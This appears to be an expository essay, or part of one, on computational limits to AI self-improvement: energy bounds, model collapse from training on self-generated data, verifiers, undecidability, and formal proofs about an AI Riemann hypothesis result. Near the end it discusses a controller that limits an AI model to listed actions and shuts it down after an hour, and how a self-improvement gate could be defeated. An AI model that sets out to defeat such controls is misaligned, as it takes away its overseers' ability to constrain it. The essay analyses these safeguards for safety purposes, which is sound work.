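Checking the Riemann hypothesis over a limited range shows how much computation a decidable question can require. A post by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the developers of a Lean library that confirms the hypothesis up to a height of 10⁸. Building the library took more than 240,000 processor hours, or about 27 years on a single processor. It has 66 million lines of code, excluding blank lines and documentation. Alpöge's proof covers all the infinitely many zeros in about 17 million lines. A better idea can thus save more work than any amount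 of faster hardware, and finding one doesn't require going beyond Turing computability.

Energy rules out most exhaustive searches. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A search that erased one bit for every possible 200-bit text, the length of 25 ordinary characters, would use as much energy as the Sun radiates in about 380,000 years.

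Access to data is a further limit. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* separates the information that data contain from what a learner with a finite budget can get out of them. Its example amounts to a coin hidden in one of n boxes. A learner that may open b of the boxes gains on average

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

bits of information about where the coin is. With 1,024 boxes, the full answer is worth 10 bits. Opening half of the boxes yields 5.5 bits on average, and opening one yields about 0.01.

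### Training on self-generated data

Several recent papers argue that progress stalls if a self-improving system tries to make up for the shortage of data by producing its own. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that revise their own text usually stop improving within a few rounds and often fail to correct their mistakes. It treats the decay of self-generated training data as a separate obstacle that would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself.

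The theoretical argument starts from the way language models learn. Let Q be the probability distribution of the texts that the present model produces, and let R be that of a successor trained on those texts. The successor's average loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

The entropy H(Q) does not depend on the successor. The second term measures how far R departs from Q and is zero only if the two are equal. The best successor is therefore an exact copy, so imitation alone does not steer the process toward improvement.

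In practice, the copy is slightly wrong because the successor learns from a finite sample. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the effect with a die. If you roll a fair die ten times and then reweight it so that each number's probability equals its share of the rolls, any number that did not come up has probability zero and can never return. There is a 73 per cent chance that at least one number disappears in the first round. If the process continues, the die eventually shows the same number every time.

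The probability that two rolls differ is a simple measure of the die's diversity. It starts at 5/6, or 83 per cent, for a fair die, and each round of N rolls multiplies it on average by 1 − 1/N. It falls to about 10 per cent after 20 rounds with ten rolls per round, or after about two million rounds with a million rolls per round. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated a similar loss of diversity in language models in 2024 and called it model collapse.

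This argument assumes that each generation's unfiltered output replaces all earlier data. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a reply by Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training. Keeping the old data can prevent the decline. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) discusses results showing that, under suitable conditions, training on a model's own predictions can produce a better model than the first.

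New outside data can also correct the process, even if their share shrinks towards zero. In a simple model, each round mixes a share α of the true distribution with a share 1 − α of the current model's distribution, which multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. The table leaves out sampling noise.

| Share of outside data in successive rounds | Error left after 9 rounds | Error left after 99 rounds |
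|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 55% | 50.5% |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 10% | 1% |
| 1/10 every time | 39% | 0.003% |

The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so the error in the third row approaches zero. The shares in the second row have a finite sum, and half of the error remains forever.

A verifier can take the place of outside data. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 real pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. Quality collapsed without a verifier, but when a verifier filtered out bad pictures, the final digits looked about as sharp as those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real pictures.

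They also proved that, for linear regression, the process converges to the verifier's own estimate. If the true value is 2, the verifier's estimate is 2.1 and the first estimate is 1.5, the estimates improve until they reach 2 and then get slightly worse as they approach 2.1. A stricter verifier changes how fast the estimates converge but not the value they converge to. Lasting improvement therefore requires an unbiased verifier.

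Proof checkers come close to this ideal, which may help explain why AI has advanced so far in mathematics. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* accepts that proof checkers, the fixed rules of a game and measured running times can keep self-generated data useful. It also describes the newest models, including Fable and Astra, as no longer purely statistical. Its argument against self-improvement therefore applies only to closed imitation, and leading AI developers are not relying on that alone.

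Progress is harder to achieve where no fixed rule defines success. A system that studies an unfamiliar physical process has to decide what to measure and which instruments to build, so it partly designs its own tests. Experiments can still prove it wrong, and it could run them without human help. But experiments take time, and faster reasoning does not always shorten them.

Super-Turing power alone would not remove the problem of self-training. The die loses numbers whether or not its starting weights are computable. An oracle would help if the system used it as a verifier or a source of new data, but the system would then again be drawing on something other than its own output.

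### Unpredictable ordinary programs

A system can be unpredictable without being super-Turing or even changing itself. The universal machine never changes, yet no program can determine for every input whether it will halt. The same goes for an AI agent that can run code. If a user asks a reliable agent to run a program and send an email when the program finishes, predicting for every program whether the agent will send the email would require solving the halting problem.

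With a deadline, the question becomes decidable, because one can run the agent until then and check the result, but there may be no much faster way. Suppose a predictor could determine in at most T/10 steps whether any given program outputs 1 within T steps. A program could then run the predictor on its own text, output 0 if the prediction is "yes", and output 1 if it is "no". For large T, the program would finish within T steps and the prediction would be wrong. So no predictor that is right about every program can always be much faster than running the program itself.

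Surprises in AI often have simpler causes than undecidability. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a Claude model had raised the proven share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent, but said it did not expect the model's techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Novaknown points out that Alpöge and Claude finished their proof three months later. The forecast may have been correct, because it concerned particular techniques, but readers could not have told from it that a full proof was so close. Undecidability played no part in this surprise, which arose because it is hard to foresee which research ideas will work.

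Undecidability also does not prevent proofs about particular programs. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. This guarantee assumes the axioms of set theory and covers every possible input, even though Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding such properties.

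A similar guarantee can cover a system with a part that nobody understands. For example, a controller might ask an AI model for one action at a time, carry out the action only if it is on a list of permitted actions, and shut everything down after an hour. If the model cannot alter the controller, one can prove that the system stops on time and never takes an unlisted action, whatever the model does. This proof would not establish that the permitted actions are harmless in combination.

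Any such proof establishes only its formal statement, which often contains mistakes. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files OpenAI released with AI-written mathematics papers did not state the theorem claimed in the paper. For the invariant subspace problem, auditors at Go Check Yourself traced the definitions to make sure that the theorem concerned closed subspaces of a Hilbert space, because the claim would be false without "closed". It is much harder to state exactly what it means for an AI system to do no harm.

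Tests with a fixed time limit also avoid undecidability, but they cover only the chosen period and inputs. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend combining these tests with limits on how a system may modify itself, sandboxing, and gradual deployment.

### What a super-Turing system would change

No ordinary program could reproduce a super-Turing system's behaviour on every input. Engineers could record its behaviour over any finite period and replay it, but they could not reliably predict its answers to new questions by simulating it on ordinary computers. Simulations of today's systems can be impractical because they need too much computation, but a super-Turing system could not be fully simulated even with unlimited time and memory.

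If an AI system could decide a set that no program can decide, formal proof could not confirm all of its answers. Suppose some fixed formal system, whose theorems are all true, could prove every answer. An ordinary program could then decide the set by searching through the proofs for one that settled each question. Since no program can decide the set, some correct answers must have no proof in that formal system. There must be infinitely many of them, because a program could store a finite number of exceptions. Stronger axioms would confirm more answers, but the same argument applies to any axioms that a program can list.

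The Riemann proof shows what would be lost, because it is so long that nobody yet understands why it works. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Terence Tao, 2026) ranks it and two other new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them, and puts a human-readable proof about fluid flow first. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide to the argument, which still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

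Yet ordinary computers could check every step of the proof, whereas a super-Turing device that only answered "true" would give mathematicians nothing to check. Rubinstein ran all 175,187 files through Lean's own checker, and a second, independently written checker accepted the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran most of the outside checks, did not understand the proof but said he was more confident in it than in any other he had encountered.

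Some safeguards would still work even if no program could compute the model's choices. The proof about the controller would hold because it doesn't depend on how the model chooses its actions.

Even a super-Turing system could not certify every improvement to itself. A gate with an oracle for the halting problem could correctly judge all ordinary programs by the simple score that Moser and colleagues use. But if the candidates can also consult the oracle, one of them can defeat the gate just as an ordinary candidate defeats an ordinary gate.

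Eberbach compares present doubts about super-Turing computing with the scepticism that AI research faced before the 1980s. The comparison is weak because no theorem ruled out AI, and AI succeeded with programs that run on ordinary computers.
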